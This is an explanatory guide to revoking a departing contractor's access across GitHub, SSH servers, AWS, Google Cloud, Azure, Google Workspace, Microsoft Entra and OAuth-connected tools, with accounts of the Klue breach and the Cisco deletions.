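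Removing a contractor also does not recover code that she has already copied. GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization* notes that a former member may still have local copies, although she can no longer update them from the organisation's repositories. If another organisation has made its own copy (a fork) of a private repository, she may keep access through that organisation. A cloud key that someone once saved in the repository is also in every copy, and removing her from GitHub does not cancel the key.

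### Suspending a managed account

With managed accounts, the company suspends the engineer's whole GitHub account by removing her from the GitHub application in its identity provider. She can no longer sign in, and her tokens, SSH keys and app authorisations no longer give access to the company's resources. Because the account belongs to the company, it holds no personal projects that the suspension could disrupt.

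Whether a contractor's credentials still exist depends on how the company deprovisions her account. GitHub's *Deprovisioning and reinstating users*, which covers the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, distinguishes soft from hard deprovisioning. Hard deprovisioning deletes her personal access tokens and SSH keys, scrambles her username and email address, and deletes the SCIM record. Soft deprovisioning only suspends the account, which can come back with its old credentials, so hard deprovisioning is safer if the company does not expect her to return.

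Managed accounts give a company much more control, but they suit employees better than freelancers. Someone has to create an account for each contractor in the identity provider, and the contractor has to keep it separate from the one she uses for other clients. Managed accounts also don't give the company control over deploy keys, because those belong to a repository rather than a user.

### Why deploy keys outlast the person who made them

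A deploy key lets a server fetch code without a human user. The private half stays on the server, and GitHub attaches the public half to a single repository. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* states that the key stays active even if its creator loses access to the repository. The key has no expiry date and usually no passphrase. It is read-only by default, but whoever adds it can grant it write access, which lets it do the same things as an organisation member with administrator rights.

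Deploy keys keep working after the engineer who set them up leaves, so that the company's website or training jobs don't stop updating. A key becomes a leftover credential only if she has a copy of the private half, for example because she generated it on her laptop and then copied it to the server. GitHub holds only the public half, so it cannot tell how many copies of the private half exist. The safe course is to replace any deploy key that she created or could have read on the server.

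Administrators can find the deploy keys that a departed contractor added. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* shows that each key's record contains the username of the person who added it, the date it was last used and whether it has write access. A script could list these keys by checking every repository for the contractor's username, but it would miss a key that a colleague added and the contractor copied from a server.

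The same documentation contains an exception. Deleting a personal access token also deletes any deploy key the engineer created with it, and the same is true of an OAuth app's token. An administrator who deletes a leaver's tokens on a managed account could therefore stop a deployment that nobody knew depended on them. Regenerating the personal access token does not delete the deploy key, and neither does revoking a GitHub App token used to create one. A company should put a replacement key on the server before it deletes the token.

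GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024) announced a setting that blocks deploy keys across an organisation or enterprise. New organisations have them blocked by default, but GitHub left them allowed in existing ones to avoid breaking anything. An older organisation, which has had more time to accumulate forgotten keys, therefore has to block them itself, which disables every deploy key it has, including those that current systems need.

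GitHub recommends GitHub Apps as a replacement. An app acting under its own identity uses tokens that expire after an hour, but it obtains them with a private key, and anyone with a copy of that key can keep requesting new tokens. If the engineer set up the app and kept the key file, removing her from the organisation does not end her access through it. The same is true of a machine user, an ordinary GitHub account that a team creates for automation, if she kept its SSH key.

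### The bulk controls of 2026

Three times in 2026, GitHub expanded administrators' powers to revoke access. The first change came in February and is described in GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026). It let enterprise owners count the credentials with SSO authorisations, block SSO logins for everyone but themselves, and withdraw all those authorisations at once. Enterprises with managed accounts could also delete every user's tokens and SSH keys. These actions break automated jobs, so GitHub told enterprises to keep them for major incidents, which made them unsuitable for a single contractor's departure.

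According to GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026), owners became able in June to apply the actions to a single user. Users could also revoke all their own credentials in one step. A client could reasonably ask a departing freelancer to do this, but she might refuse because it would also cancel the tokens she uses for other clients.

The August change let administrators choose which type of credential to act on. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* gives the example of deleting all of one managed user's personal access tokens but keeping their SSH keys. The change also made the bulk actions available to the owners of a single organisation. GitHub's current guide recommends the actions on individual users for routine access cleanup as well as for incidents, so they are now suitable for ordinary offboarding.

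A company's options for revoking credentials on GitHub depend on how it has set up its accounts. Companies with managed accounts can delete credentials, while those with personal accounts and SSO can only withdraw the credentials' authorisations. Companies without managed accounts or SSO can do neither, though an enterprise policy can make all personal access tokens expire. None of these actions directly covers deploy keys or the one-hour tokens that GitHub Apps use under their own identity. Deletion runs in batches, so a replacement token created before the process finishes may be deleted with the old ones.

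### The Klue breach

Klue sells software that helps salespeople track competitors. Its Battlecards app can read a customer's records in Salesforce, where many companies keep business contacts and sales notes. Each customer authorizes this access through an OAuth grant, and Klue stored the resulting tokens in its own integration service. In June 2026 an attacker stole those tokens and used them to copy customers' Salesforce data.

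The attackers got in with an old credential that nobody had revoked when the work it was created for ended. NHIMG, which sells training on managing machine credentials, quotes a Klue spokesperson as telling TechCrunch that the company had originally provided it to a third party in 2022 for a limited pilot. Huntress (2026), a security company that was among the victims, reports that Klue created it to prototype an integration and later abandoned the project.

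Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) gives the findings of the security company that Klue hired to investigate. With details from other investigators, the attack went as follows:

1. On 11 June the attacker used a GitHub personal access token to add unauthorised code to Klue's integration service. Datadog, which made its own reconstruction, saw the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC.
2. The new code collected the access tokens and refresh tokens that customers had granted to Klue, including those for Salesforce.
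3. The attacker presented those tokens to Salesforce and queried customers' records directly. This required no password or second factor, because the customers had already approved Klue's app.
4. Automated scripts exported the records in bulk. The security company ReliaQuest saw almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes at one customer, according to NHIMG, and more than six hours of extraction at another.

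Salesforce notified Klue of suspicious activity on 12 June. Klue says it shut down the affected parts of the service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials that same morning. Datadog dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. On 17 June Salesforce (2026) blocked the Klue app and said the problem did not arise from a vulnerability in its own platform.

The attacker mostly took business information. Huntress lost contact details, price quotes and sales notes, but no passwords or payment card data. LastPass, which makes a password manager, confirmed the attacker had obtained the OAuth tokens Klue held for it. Its stolen records included customers' names, addresses and support cases, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust, LastPass Impacted by Klue-Salesforce Incident*, but customers' password vaults were not affected. The largest theft that Obsidian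 Security analysed involved about 13.9 million records, according to NHIMG.

The breach shows why permission to change code can be more useful to an attacker than permission to read it. The GitHub token let the attacker alter a program that had access to the tokens for many Salesforce accounts, although it could not open those accounts directly. A company that ranks leftover credentials by what each can reach directly would underrate a token or deploy key with write access to a single repository whose code handles customers' credentials.

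### How many customers lost data

Klue has not published the number of victims, so the confirmed count depends on companies coming forward. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* names 11, including Gong, HackerOne, Snyk and Tanium. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, puts the figure at more than a dozen. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* gives the highest count of confirmed victims, roughly two dozen.

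A group called Icarus carried out the attack and began emailing victims on 16 June. Later that month, Klue told customers that Icarus was deleting the data, but that a second group had obtained some of it from Icarus. The second group demanded payment and claimed the breach had affected 195 Klue customers. Huntress reported a list of nearly 200 company names and called the claims unverified.

Public evidence supports a count of at least two dozen victims, but the total is unknown because some victims may have told only their own customers or nobody at all. Klue has hundreds of customers, but not all of them had connected it to Salesforce. A group demanding ransom benefits from claiming a high number, and Icarus told Klue that the second group had only samples from some customers.

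### What Klue changed

After the breach, Klue banned personal access tokens, both classic and fine-grained, throughout its GitHub organisation. It moved its automated jobs to GitHub Apps and other short-lived credentials. It also added automated scanning for secrets in code, more detailed logs, and limits on which programs may run in its build and release process.

Owners of a GitHub organisation cannot list classic personal access tokens, but they can ban them, which blocks even the tokens they don't know about. This is a stronger measure than asking every departing contractor for a list. Every script that relied on a classic token then needs another way to authenticate. The ban does not affect SSH keys or deploy keys, and a company that moves to GitHub Apps has to protect the apps' private keys.

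The other measures might have limited the damage or revealed it sooner. Scanning finds tokens saved in code, but nobody has shown that this token leaked that way. Controls on the release process could have stopped the attacker's code or raised an alarm. Revoking the credential when the pilot ended would have taken much less effort than any of these.

### What nobody has explained about the token

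CrowdStrike did not establish how the attacker obtained the token. In its summary, Klue calls the token "previously compromised" but does not say when it was compromised. According to The Next Web, Klue has also not identified the third party in the 2022 pilot or explained why the credential stayed active for four years. The third party may have been a contractor in the ordinary sense or another company testing a product. No one has publicly accused it of misusing the credential.

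Descriptions of the credential also changed over time. In June, Klue called it a "legacy credential associated with an integration service", according to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, and FINRA called it a service-account credential. Klue's later summary of CrowdStrike's findings specifies a GitHub personal access token but does not mention 2022. NHIMG treats the token and the credential from the pilot as the same. That is the natural reading, since each is described as the attacker's way in, but Klue's summary does not confirm it.

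If they are the same, the token was between about 3 years 5 months and 4 years 5 months old when the attacker used it. The exposure window was shorter by the length of the pilot, and Klue has not said when the pilot ended.

Huntress describes the token as "long-disused but still active", but GitHub says that it automatically revokes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year. Neither Klue nor Huntress has said when anyone last used the token before 11 June, and no published account explains the apparent conflict.

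## SSH keys on servers and cloud access keys

When the company removes the engineer from its GitHub organisation, her SSH key no longer gives access to the company's private code. The same key may still work on the training server, because the list of accepted keys there is usually a text file on that machine that somebody has to edit. Cloud providers also issue long-lived keys. Each key belongs to an identity inside the cloud, and disabling a person's central account often has no effect on that identity.

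### How a server accepts a key

SSH, or Secure Shell, is the usual way to log in to a Linux server over a network. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a guide that NIST published, describe the login with a key pair. It goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer generates two matching keys on her laptop. The private key stays there, ideally under a passphrase.
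2. An administrator adds the public key to a file of authorised keys on the server. The file belongs to one account on that machine, for example an account called "trainer".
3. The engineer asks to log in as trainer. Her laptop checks the server's own key, to make sure it has reached the right machine, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
4. Her laptop uses the private key to sign data that is unique to this connection. The private key itself never crosses the network.
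5. The server checks the signature against the public keys in trainer's file. If one fits, she gets in with all of trainer's permissions.

SSH key login does not involve the identity provider. The server checks only that whoever is connecting has the private key, so a copy works as well as the original.

An administrator can add limits beside a key in the file, such as the single command it can be used to run or the network addresses it can be used from. If the engineer's key works only from the office network, a copy on her laptop at home is of little use. Ylonen and colleagues recommend both limits for keys that programs use.

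Deleting the engineer's line from the file blocks her next login but doesn't close connections she already has open. According to the OpenBSD manual for *sshd*, the most common SSH server program, *sshd* starts a separate process for each connection. That process checks the key at the start and runs until the connection closes, so an administrator who needs her out immediately also has to end her open connections.

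### Why a disabled account can still log in

Many servers have local accounts, which an administrator creates on the machine itself. Disabling the engineer's central account does not affect them. According to the Linux manual page *passwd(1)*, locking a local account's password puts an exclamation mark in front of the stored password so that no typed password can match it, but the account stays active and its user may still log in with an SSH key. To disable the account, the administrator has to give it an expiry date in the past.

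Other servers look up their accounts in a central directory, and locking an account there doesn't always block logins with an SSH key. Red Hat's *SSSD does not honor openldap account lock policy* describes one such case. SSSD is a program that connects a Linux server to a directory, and OpenLDAP is a widely used directory. On versions 6 to 9 of Red Hat's Linux, after an administrator locked a user's account in OpenLDAP, the user could still log in with a valid SSH key. The lock was part of the directory's password policy, which the server checked only when a user logged in with a password. Adding a few lines of configuration makes SSSD check for a lock however the user logs in.

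Red Hat also recorded a related fault in version 6, since fixed, that let people with disabled Microsoft Active Directory accounts log in by SSH key. Both reports concern particular combinations of software, and many servers do block disabled users. A company can check its own servers by disabling a test account and trying to log in with that account's key.

Even a correct check covers only the account the person logs in to. If the engineer's public key is in the file of the shared trainer account, she logs in as trainer, and the server does not check her own account. The right step is to delete her key from trainer's file. In *Offboarding access revocation*, Kwak (2026) warns against deleting a shared account because a leaver had used it, since this locks out everybody else.

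Kwak works for AlpacaX, which sells software for controlling access to servers, and he acknowledges a gap in its product. The software updates a person's group memberships from the identity provider only when that person signs in. Someone who has left never signs in again, so an administrator has to remove their access by hand.

### How keys multiply

Teams usually configure one server, save its disk as an image and start further servers from that image. Suppose the first server had the engineer's public key in trainer's file and the team has since started 40 servers from its image. On her last day, an administrator deletes the key from all 40. The image still contains the key, so the next server the team starts from it will accept her key.

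A nightly job that copies files from one server to another logs in with a private key stored on the first server's disk, usually without a passphrase. Anyone who could read that file during their engagement may have a copy of the key, and the second server may hold a key to a third. Deleting a departing administrator's personal key therefore isn't enough. Ylonen and colleagues advise replacing the keys of automated jobs whenever an administrator responsible for them leaves or changes roles.

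Users can also add public keys to their own accounts, because on most servers the owner of an account can edit its key file. They often do this for innocent reasons, such as getting a new laptop. But nobody approves the new key, and Ylonen and colleagues note that it can go unnoticed for years. They strongly recommend moving key files to a location where only administrators can change them.

NIST's 2015 guide "Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)" reported that some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access, and that many organisations didn't know how many they had or who held copies. These are practitioners' estimates and are more than a decade old. The guide's two lead authors worked for SSH Communications Security and Venafi, which sold key management. The guide also says that many unused keys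 "likely belong to users who have left the organization", though this is a judgement rather than a count.

Unneeded keys are hard to count because a key that nobody has used this month may still matter. The guide suggests watching the logs for six to 12 months before removing unused keys, and testing disaster recovery during that time, since some keys are used only in emergencies. It describes a complete inventory of private keys as infeasible because the files are small enough for somebody to print on paper and type back in. A company therefore has to work from the servers, where it can at least list every public key they accept.

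### Keys without an end date and certificates with one

A plain SSH key has no expiry date, so it works until somebody removes the public half from every server that accepts it. Ylonen and colleagues recommend setting a maximum lifetime for keys, but somebody has to enforce it by replacing old keys. Current SSH servers also let an administrator write an expiry date beside a key in the file of accepted keys. This would suit a contractor with a fixed end date, provided the administrator does it on every server.

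An SSH certificate can include an expiry date. OpenSSH, the project behind the most widely used SSH software, describes a certificate as a key, some identity information and usage options, all signed with another trusted key. The server stores only the public half of the signing key and accepts any valid certificate signed with the private half, so nobody has to add an engineer's key to a file on each server and remove it later.

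A company can connect SSH certificates to single sign-on. For example, an engineer logs in through the identity provider at 9 a.m., and a signing service gives her a certificate valid for eight hours. If an administrator disables her central account at noon, she can't get another certificate, but her current one works until 5 p.m., which leaves five hours of exposure.

An SSH certificate expires only if the issuer sets an end date, because OpenSSH certificates are valid indefinitely by default. Key files also keep working alongside certificates until an administrator disables them, so a company that adds certificates but keeps the old files still has all its leftover keys. Anyone with a copy of the private signing key can issue new certificates, so it is the first thing to replace if a departing contractor ran the signing service.

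Ylonen and colleagues raised another objection to certificates in 2015. An administrator can see which plain keys a server accepts by reading its files, but a server that uses certificates holds only the signing key, and most organisations at the time kept no systematic record of the certificates they had issued. The lack of a record matters much less for certificates that last a working day than for those that last a year.

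### Long-lived keys at three cloud providers

A program outside the cloud, such as a script on a laptop that uploads a dataset, must prove its identity to the cloud provider. AWS (Amazon's cloud service), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure each offer a long-lived secret for this, but all three now advise customers to use other methods where possible.

| | AWS access key | Google Cloud service account key | Azure client secret |
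|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | An IAM user, or the account's root user | A service account | A registered application |
| Lifetime | No expiry | No expiry by default | Set at creation, up to 24 months |
| If the company disables its creator's central account | Still works | Still works | Works until its end date |
| What ends it | Deactivating or deleting the key, or deleting the IAM user | Deleting the key, or disabling the service account | Expiry, or deleting the secret or the application |

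An IAM user is an account in AWS's Identity and Access Management system. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes an access key as an identifier and a secret, and limits each user to two keys. AWS states elsewhere in its guide that these keys never expire. An administrator who finds a key in an old script can tell its type from the identifier, which begins with AKIA for a long-term key and ASIA for a temporary one.

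If the engineer has her own IAM user, deleting it disables that user's access keys. But if she also created an IAM user called "nightly-upload" for a script, an administrator who deletes only the user in her name leaves nightly-upload and its key in place.

On Google Cloud, an access key belongs to a service account, which belongs to a program or team from the start. According to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, each service account can have up to ten keys. Creating a key in the web console downloads a file, which the person can move or rename. The key may also work outside the cloud project, since service accounts can log in to other Google services, such as Google Workspace and YouTube, where those services permit it.

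A company can set an organisation-wide policy that limits how long such keys last or stops people from creating them. Google Cloud bans new keys by default for new organisations, but older customers have to turn the ban on themselves, and keys created before the ban continue to work.

Azure is the only one of the three that requires an end date. A client secret is a password for an application that a company has registered in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. Microsoft caps its life at 24 months, recommends less than 12, and advises against using client secrets in production. An older Microsoft post described a plan to apply the two-year maximum to both its web portal and its API. That suggests the two once had different limits, so the end dates of old secrets are worth checking. If the engineer creates a secret on her last day and chooses the maximum, it outlasts her engagement by two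 years. Disabling her own account doesn't affect the secret, even if the account is in the same Entra directory, because the secret belongs to the application.

All three providers show the secret only once, when somebody creates it. The creator could therefore have kept a copy, and the company can't look the secret up later to search for other copies. If the engineer made a key for a program that has to keep running, the company needs to create a second key, give it to the program, confirm that it works and then delete the first. AWS allows two keys per user, which is enough for this unless both are already in use.

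### How a single sign-on user acquires a permanent identity

Unlike IAM users, people who sign in to AWS through an outside identity provider get only temporary access. A company that has connected its cloud account to SSO may assume that disabling a person's central account ends their cloud access.

Temporary access works well for a person at a keyboard but is inconvenient for a script that runs every night, or for an older tool that requires an access key during set-up. If the engineer's permissions allow it, she creates an IAM user for the script and pastes its key into the configuration. She has done nothing improper, but the AWS account now contains a permanent identity with no link to the identity provider, and its key will still work after her last day.

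The company can prevent most of this by letting only a few administrators create IAM users and access keys. It can also list its existing IAM users, which is quick in an account where people are supposed to log in through SSO. Each one needs an owner and a reason to exist. Before deleting a key, an administrator can check CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, to see where the key is still in use and what would break.

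### How long temporary credentials outlast a user's removal

People who log in to AWS through SSO usually work in a role, a set of permissions they take on for a limited time. Credentials for a role last an hour by default, according to AWS, and a company can extend this to 12 hours. Google Cloud's short-lived tokens for service accounts also last an hour by default.

Those credentials do not stop working when the company disables the user. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, a user disabled or deleted in AWS's own SSO service loses access to the sign-in portal immediately and to open AWS applications within 30 minutes. A role session that has already begun runs to its set end, so that long commands don't fail halfway. If the engineer starts a 12-hour session at 8:30 and an administrator disables her at 9:00, she can keep working in the AWS account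 until 20:30.

Two AWS pages give conflicting accounts of whether she can start another session after that. According to the page on sessions, disabling a user prevents new role sessions at once. But AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* warns that a disabled user with an open portal session can keep taking new roles until an administrator removes her assignments. A portal session can last up to 90 days if the company allows it. An administrator should plan as if the second page is correct, because removing the assignments takes little effort and the 12-hour limit provides much less protection if she can start new sessions.

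For an emergency, AWS recommends a particular order:

1. Add the user to a policy, prepared in advance, that denies her every action. This cuts off the role sessions that are already running.
2. Remove all her role assignments, including those she has through groups.
3. Disable her in the company's identity provider, if it uses an outside one.
4. Delete her open portal session.
5. Disable her in AWS's SSO service.
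6. Keep the denial in place for at least 12 hours, until every old role session has expired.

An administrator who disables her user account before deleting the session must re-enable the account to delete the session from the console. For a contractor who leaves on good terms, removing the assignments and ending the portal session on the last evening would normally be enough, since any remaining role session expires by the next morning.

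Machine-learning jobs can run for much longer than 12 hours. AWS (2025) introduced "user background sessions" for SageMaker Studio, its workspace for building models. They let a training job run for up to 90 days with the permissions of the person who started it, even if that person signs out. AWS's table of what access a disabled user loses and when doesn't list these sessions. Before closing the engineer's account, the company should therefore list the jobs she started and decide which to stop.

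### The Cisco deletions

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh, a software engineer employed by Cisco, resigned in about April 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020), he admitted accessing Cisco's infrastructure on AWS without permission on 24 September 2018. He also admitted deploying code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines supporting WebEx Teams, Cisco's application for meetings, messages and file sharing.

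More than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in employee time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. The attack did not compromise any customer data. The subheading of the Justice Department's announcement describes the accounts as deleted, but the text describes them more precisely as "shut down for up to two weeks".

In *United States v. Ramesh*, the defendant pleaded guilty in August 2020 to one count of intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* reports that Judge Lucy Koh sentenced him in December to 24 months in prison, a $15,000 fine and a year of supervised release.

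If he left during April, 147 to 176 days passed before the deletions. If he used a credential from his old job, it remained valid for at least that long after he left, but neither announcement identifies the credential. In *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, published in the trade publication ITPro, Bradbury writes that Ramesh used "his AWS key" but gives no source. The phrase could mean an access key for an IAM user in his name or a key that belonged to a program he had worked on.

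The evidence that identified Ramesh shows who ran the code, but not how the code got into Cisco's AWS account. Bradbury reports that Ramesh launched the attack from his work computer without disguising the connection, and that the computer held records of searches about deleting Amazon servers. Ramesh had also registered the Google Cloud account in his own name and paid for it with his own credit card.

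AWS currently limits role sessions to 12 hours, so a session from April would have expired months before September. Unless the limits were very different in 2018, Ramesh either had a long-lived key that Cisco had left active, or could still obtain new temporary credentials five months after he resigned, through a working login or some other means that Cisco had left him.

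## OAuth grants, open sessions and AI agents acting for a user

An engineer usually stores her own SSH and cloud keys, but an OAuth grant leaves the credential with another company. When she lets a diagramming tool read her work Google Drive files, the tool's maker receives the tokens and stores them on its own servers. She may never see them, and a search of her laptop would not find them.

### How an OAuth grant works

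Google describes the procedure for developers whose applications use its services. For a diagramming tool that runs on a web server, it goes roughly like this:

1. The tool's developer registers it with Google and receives a client ID and a client secret, which identify the tool in later requests.
2. The engineer clicks a button to connect her Drive. The tool sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
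3. Google checks who she is and asks whether she agrees. She may accept some scopes and refuse others.
4. Google sends her browser back to the tool with a short code, which the tool exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
5. The tool attaches the access token to each request for her files. The token covers only the scopes she accepted, so a token for her calendar can't open her contacts.
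6. When the access token expires, usually after an hour, the tool sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token.

The engineer takes part only in steps 2 and 3. The tool can repeat step 6 for years without her password, her phone or an open browser. If it copies her files every night, it will keep doing so after she has forgotten about it, and even after her last day unless the grant has ended.

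Some refresh tokens stop working without anyone revoking them. Google cancels a token that an application has not used for six months, according to *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a post by Unified.to, which sells software for connecting applications. If the developer has left an application in "testing" status, its refresh tokens last seven days, unless it asks only for basic profile details. Google also allows each application 100 refresh tokens per account and cancels the oldest when the application requests another. None of these limits depends on whether the user still works for the company, and the six-month limit never affects a tool that uses its token every night.

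Attackers can also steal refresh tokens from the company that stores them, as happened at Klue. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat tool owned by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which cut off the attackers but also disconnected every customer using the tool.

### Suspension and deletion in Google Workspace

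Companies often suspend a leaver's Google account instead of deleting it. According to Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*, a suspended user can't open Gmail, Drive or other Google services, but the data stays and an administrator can restore the account at any time. If she is in a Google Chat conversation when the administrator suspends her, she can continue the conversation until the session ends.

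Suspension also resets her sign-in cookies, which signs her out of her browsers. Google warns that a cookie reset does not sign a user out of apps such as Gmail and Drive for desktop. The suspension should stop those apps from fetching anything new, but files already on her laptop remain there.

Google's instructions for suspending a user don't mention OAuth grants. According to Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023), Google keeps the grants during a suspension, and they work again if an administrator restores the account. Suppose the company suspends the engineer in June and briefly restores her account in August to recover a document. If the account is still active that night, the diagramming tool's nightly run could copy her files again. Nudge Security says that users have ten grants on average and that removing each one by hand takes several clicks. It sells a tool that automates the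 removal, so it has a reason to emphasize the difficulty.

In its checklist for departing users, Google lists revoking all OAuth tokens as a separate step, along with resetting cookies and removing app passwords. Google calls deleting the account the best way to keep a former user out. A company that wants to keep the account for its data can complete every step except deletion.

Changing the password revokes only some OAuth grants. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* says that a change cancels access and refresh tokens for applications that can read the user's mail, except programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its office suite. So if the engineer wrote an Apps Script program that forwards certain messages to a spreadsheet, a new password would not stop it. It also would not end the diagramming tool's grant, which covers files and not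 mail.

### Disabling an account in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 uses Entra for logins. Entra's access tokens last an hour by default, and each time an application uses a refresh token to renew one, Microsoft checks whether the user is still allowed in, so disabling the engineer's account stops the renewals. If a tool renewed its token at 8:50 and an administrator disables her account at 9:00, the tool can keep reading her files until 9:50. Over many departures, the delay between disabling an account and ending the tool's access would average about half an hour.

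Microsoft treats disabling an account and revoking its sessions as separate steps. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in June Microsoft added instructions for doing both in its admin console. According to Microsoft's *user* reference for developers, revoking sessions writes the current time to the user's record, which invalidates all the refresh tokens that applications hold for that user and the session cookies in the user's browser.

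The extra step matters most if the engineer comes back. Tokens issued before the recorded time stay invalid when the company re-enables her account for a second contract. If the administrator had only disabled the account, an unexpired refresh token could start working again.

Neither step cancels an ordinary access token. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), instructions from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, states that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and only expire. This is out of date for part of Microsoft 365.

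### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft closes most of the one-hour gap with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra tells a service about important changes to a user instead of waiting for the token to expire. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the public preview to October 2020 and general availability to January 2022. Entra sends a notice when:

- somebody disables or deletes the account
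- the user's password changes
- somebody turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens
- Entra's own monitoring rates the user as high risk

The service then refuses the user's token, even though its signature is valid and it has not expired. Microsoft says a user loses access to email, calendar, Teams and SharePoint files within minutes. When it announced the feature, Microsoft warned that a notice could take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

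Tokens under this system can be valid for up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Microsoft reasons that a short expiry adds little now that events end access, and that applications run more smoothly if they renew tokens less often. This is sensible as long as notices of those events arrive. If one went missing, a token could keep working until the next day.

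The feature's coverage is also incomplete. In Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, it is supported only in Dataverse, the platform's data store. CISA's statement still applies to the rest of the platform. A contractor could lose access to her email within minutes of her account being disabled but keep using another Power Platform service until her token expired.

### Installations that do not depend on the user

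The diagramming tool uses the engineer's own access, so it stops working once Google blocks her account. An administrator can also install an application for the whole company, and that installation usually keeps working no matter who leaves. On Google, such an application can use a service account, which doesn't need any user's consent and can receive delegated access to company data. Slack similarly separates user tokens, which act for one member, from bot tokens, which belong to the installed app.

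Suppose the engineer had administrator rights and installed a tool that transcribes everyone's meetings. The company wants the tool, like a deploy key, to keep working after she leaves. But she may have kept a copy of the secret the application logs in with. She may also have her own login at the transcription company, where she can read the transcripts directly. Suspending her Google account affects neither, so somebody has to replace the secret and remove her from the transcription tool.

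The opposite mistake is to run a company process on one person's grant. If the engineer connected the sales dashboard through her own account, the dashboard stops updating when the company suspends that account. A colleague under pressure to get the figures may ask for the account to be restored. Restoring it leaves the company with an orphaned account and makes her other grants work again. Google also tells developers not to run long jobs on a server with a user's credentials, but its reason is that some companies require Google Cloud users to log in again every one to 24 hours, which a server can't do.

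### Sessions that outlast the login

Ending a grant or an Entra login leaves the application's own session open, as with the engineer's wiki. Microsoft says Entra cannot directly revoke such a session. Automatic deprovisioning, which Entra typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, helps only if the application then ends the session itself.

A person who signs in to Slack with Google gets a Slack session that can last for weeks or months with continued use, according to Nudge Security. She may still be able to read the company's messages after it suspends her Google account, so the company has to deactivate her Slack account as well.

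The same problem arises between Okta and Google. In *Block users from accessing gmail while suspended in Okta*, an Okta customer, 0i7u0, reported that people suspended in Okta could still read their Gmail on phones and tablets. An Okta employee replied that suspension blocks logins to Okta but does not affect how long an application's session lasts, and that an administrator would have to clear the session on Google's side.

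| What the administrator does | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends the user in Google | Use of Google services and browser sign-ins | An open Chat session; sessions in applications such as Slack; grants, if somebody restores the account |
| Changes the user's Google password | Tokens that can read mail | Apps Script programs; grants for other data |
| Disables the user in Entra | New logins and new tokens | Ordinary access tokens, for up to an hour by default; applications' own sessions |
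| Revokes the user's sessions in Entra | Refresh tokens and Entra's browser cookies | The same access tokens and applications' own sessions |
| Suspends the user in Okta | New logins through Okta | Sessions already open in applications |

### What researchers found in 2018

The best-known measurement of this problem is a 2018 study of consumer websites and apps, *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues asked what a person can do after somebody breaks into the account she uses to log in to other services. They chose 29 popular websites and 66 popular iPhone apps that accepted Facebook logins, created an account on each through Facebook and used the service normally. Then, acting as the attacker, they used a copied Facebook session cookie in a clean browser to log in to the same accounts.

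After gaining access, they tested six ways to end the attacker's access on every service: logging out of Facebook, logging out of the service, changing the Facebook password, setting or changing a password at the service, withdrawing the service's permission at Facebook, and ending the service's active sessions.

Only ten of the 95 services (10.5%) let the user see and end active sessions. At 71 of them (74.7%), the user had no way to remove the attacker. Changing the Facebook password, the nearest equivalent to disabling a central account, logged the user out of only seven services. At Goodreads, withdrawing the Facebook permission and ending all sessions removed the attacker from the website but not from the app.

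These percentages don't carry over to a company's offboarding, because Ghasemisharif and colleagues hand-picked popular consumer services, whose users have no administrator to call. Business applications usually let an administrator remove a user, which may also end her sessions. But the underlying cause, that each application runs its own sessions, applies to companies too.

Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed a remedy called "single sign-off". The identity provider would keep a list of the applications a user had logged in to and send each a signed message to end all her sessions and cancel her tokens. They compared it with a draft by Michael Jones and John Bradley for logging users out of OpenID Connect applications. That draft gave developers more options and advised that refresh tokens meant for use while the user is away should normally not be revoked. Ghasemisharif and colleagues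 objected that an attacker could keep access through those tokens. A departed contractor's nightly tool could also keep access this way.

### Shared Signals and session-revocation events

In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, approved the final version of a general standard for such messages, the Shared Signals Framework. It lets an identity provider notify other companies' applications about security events, much as Entra notifies Microsoft's own services. The standard events include session revocation. When an administrator disables the engineer's account, the identity provider could send this event to the wiki, which could then end her session within seconds.

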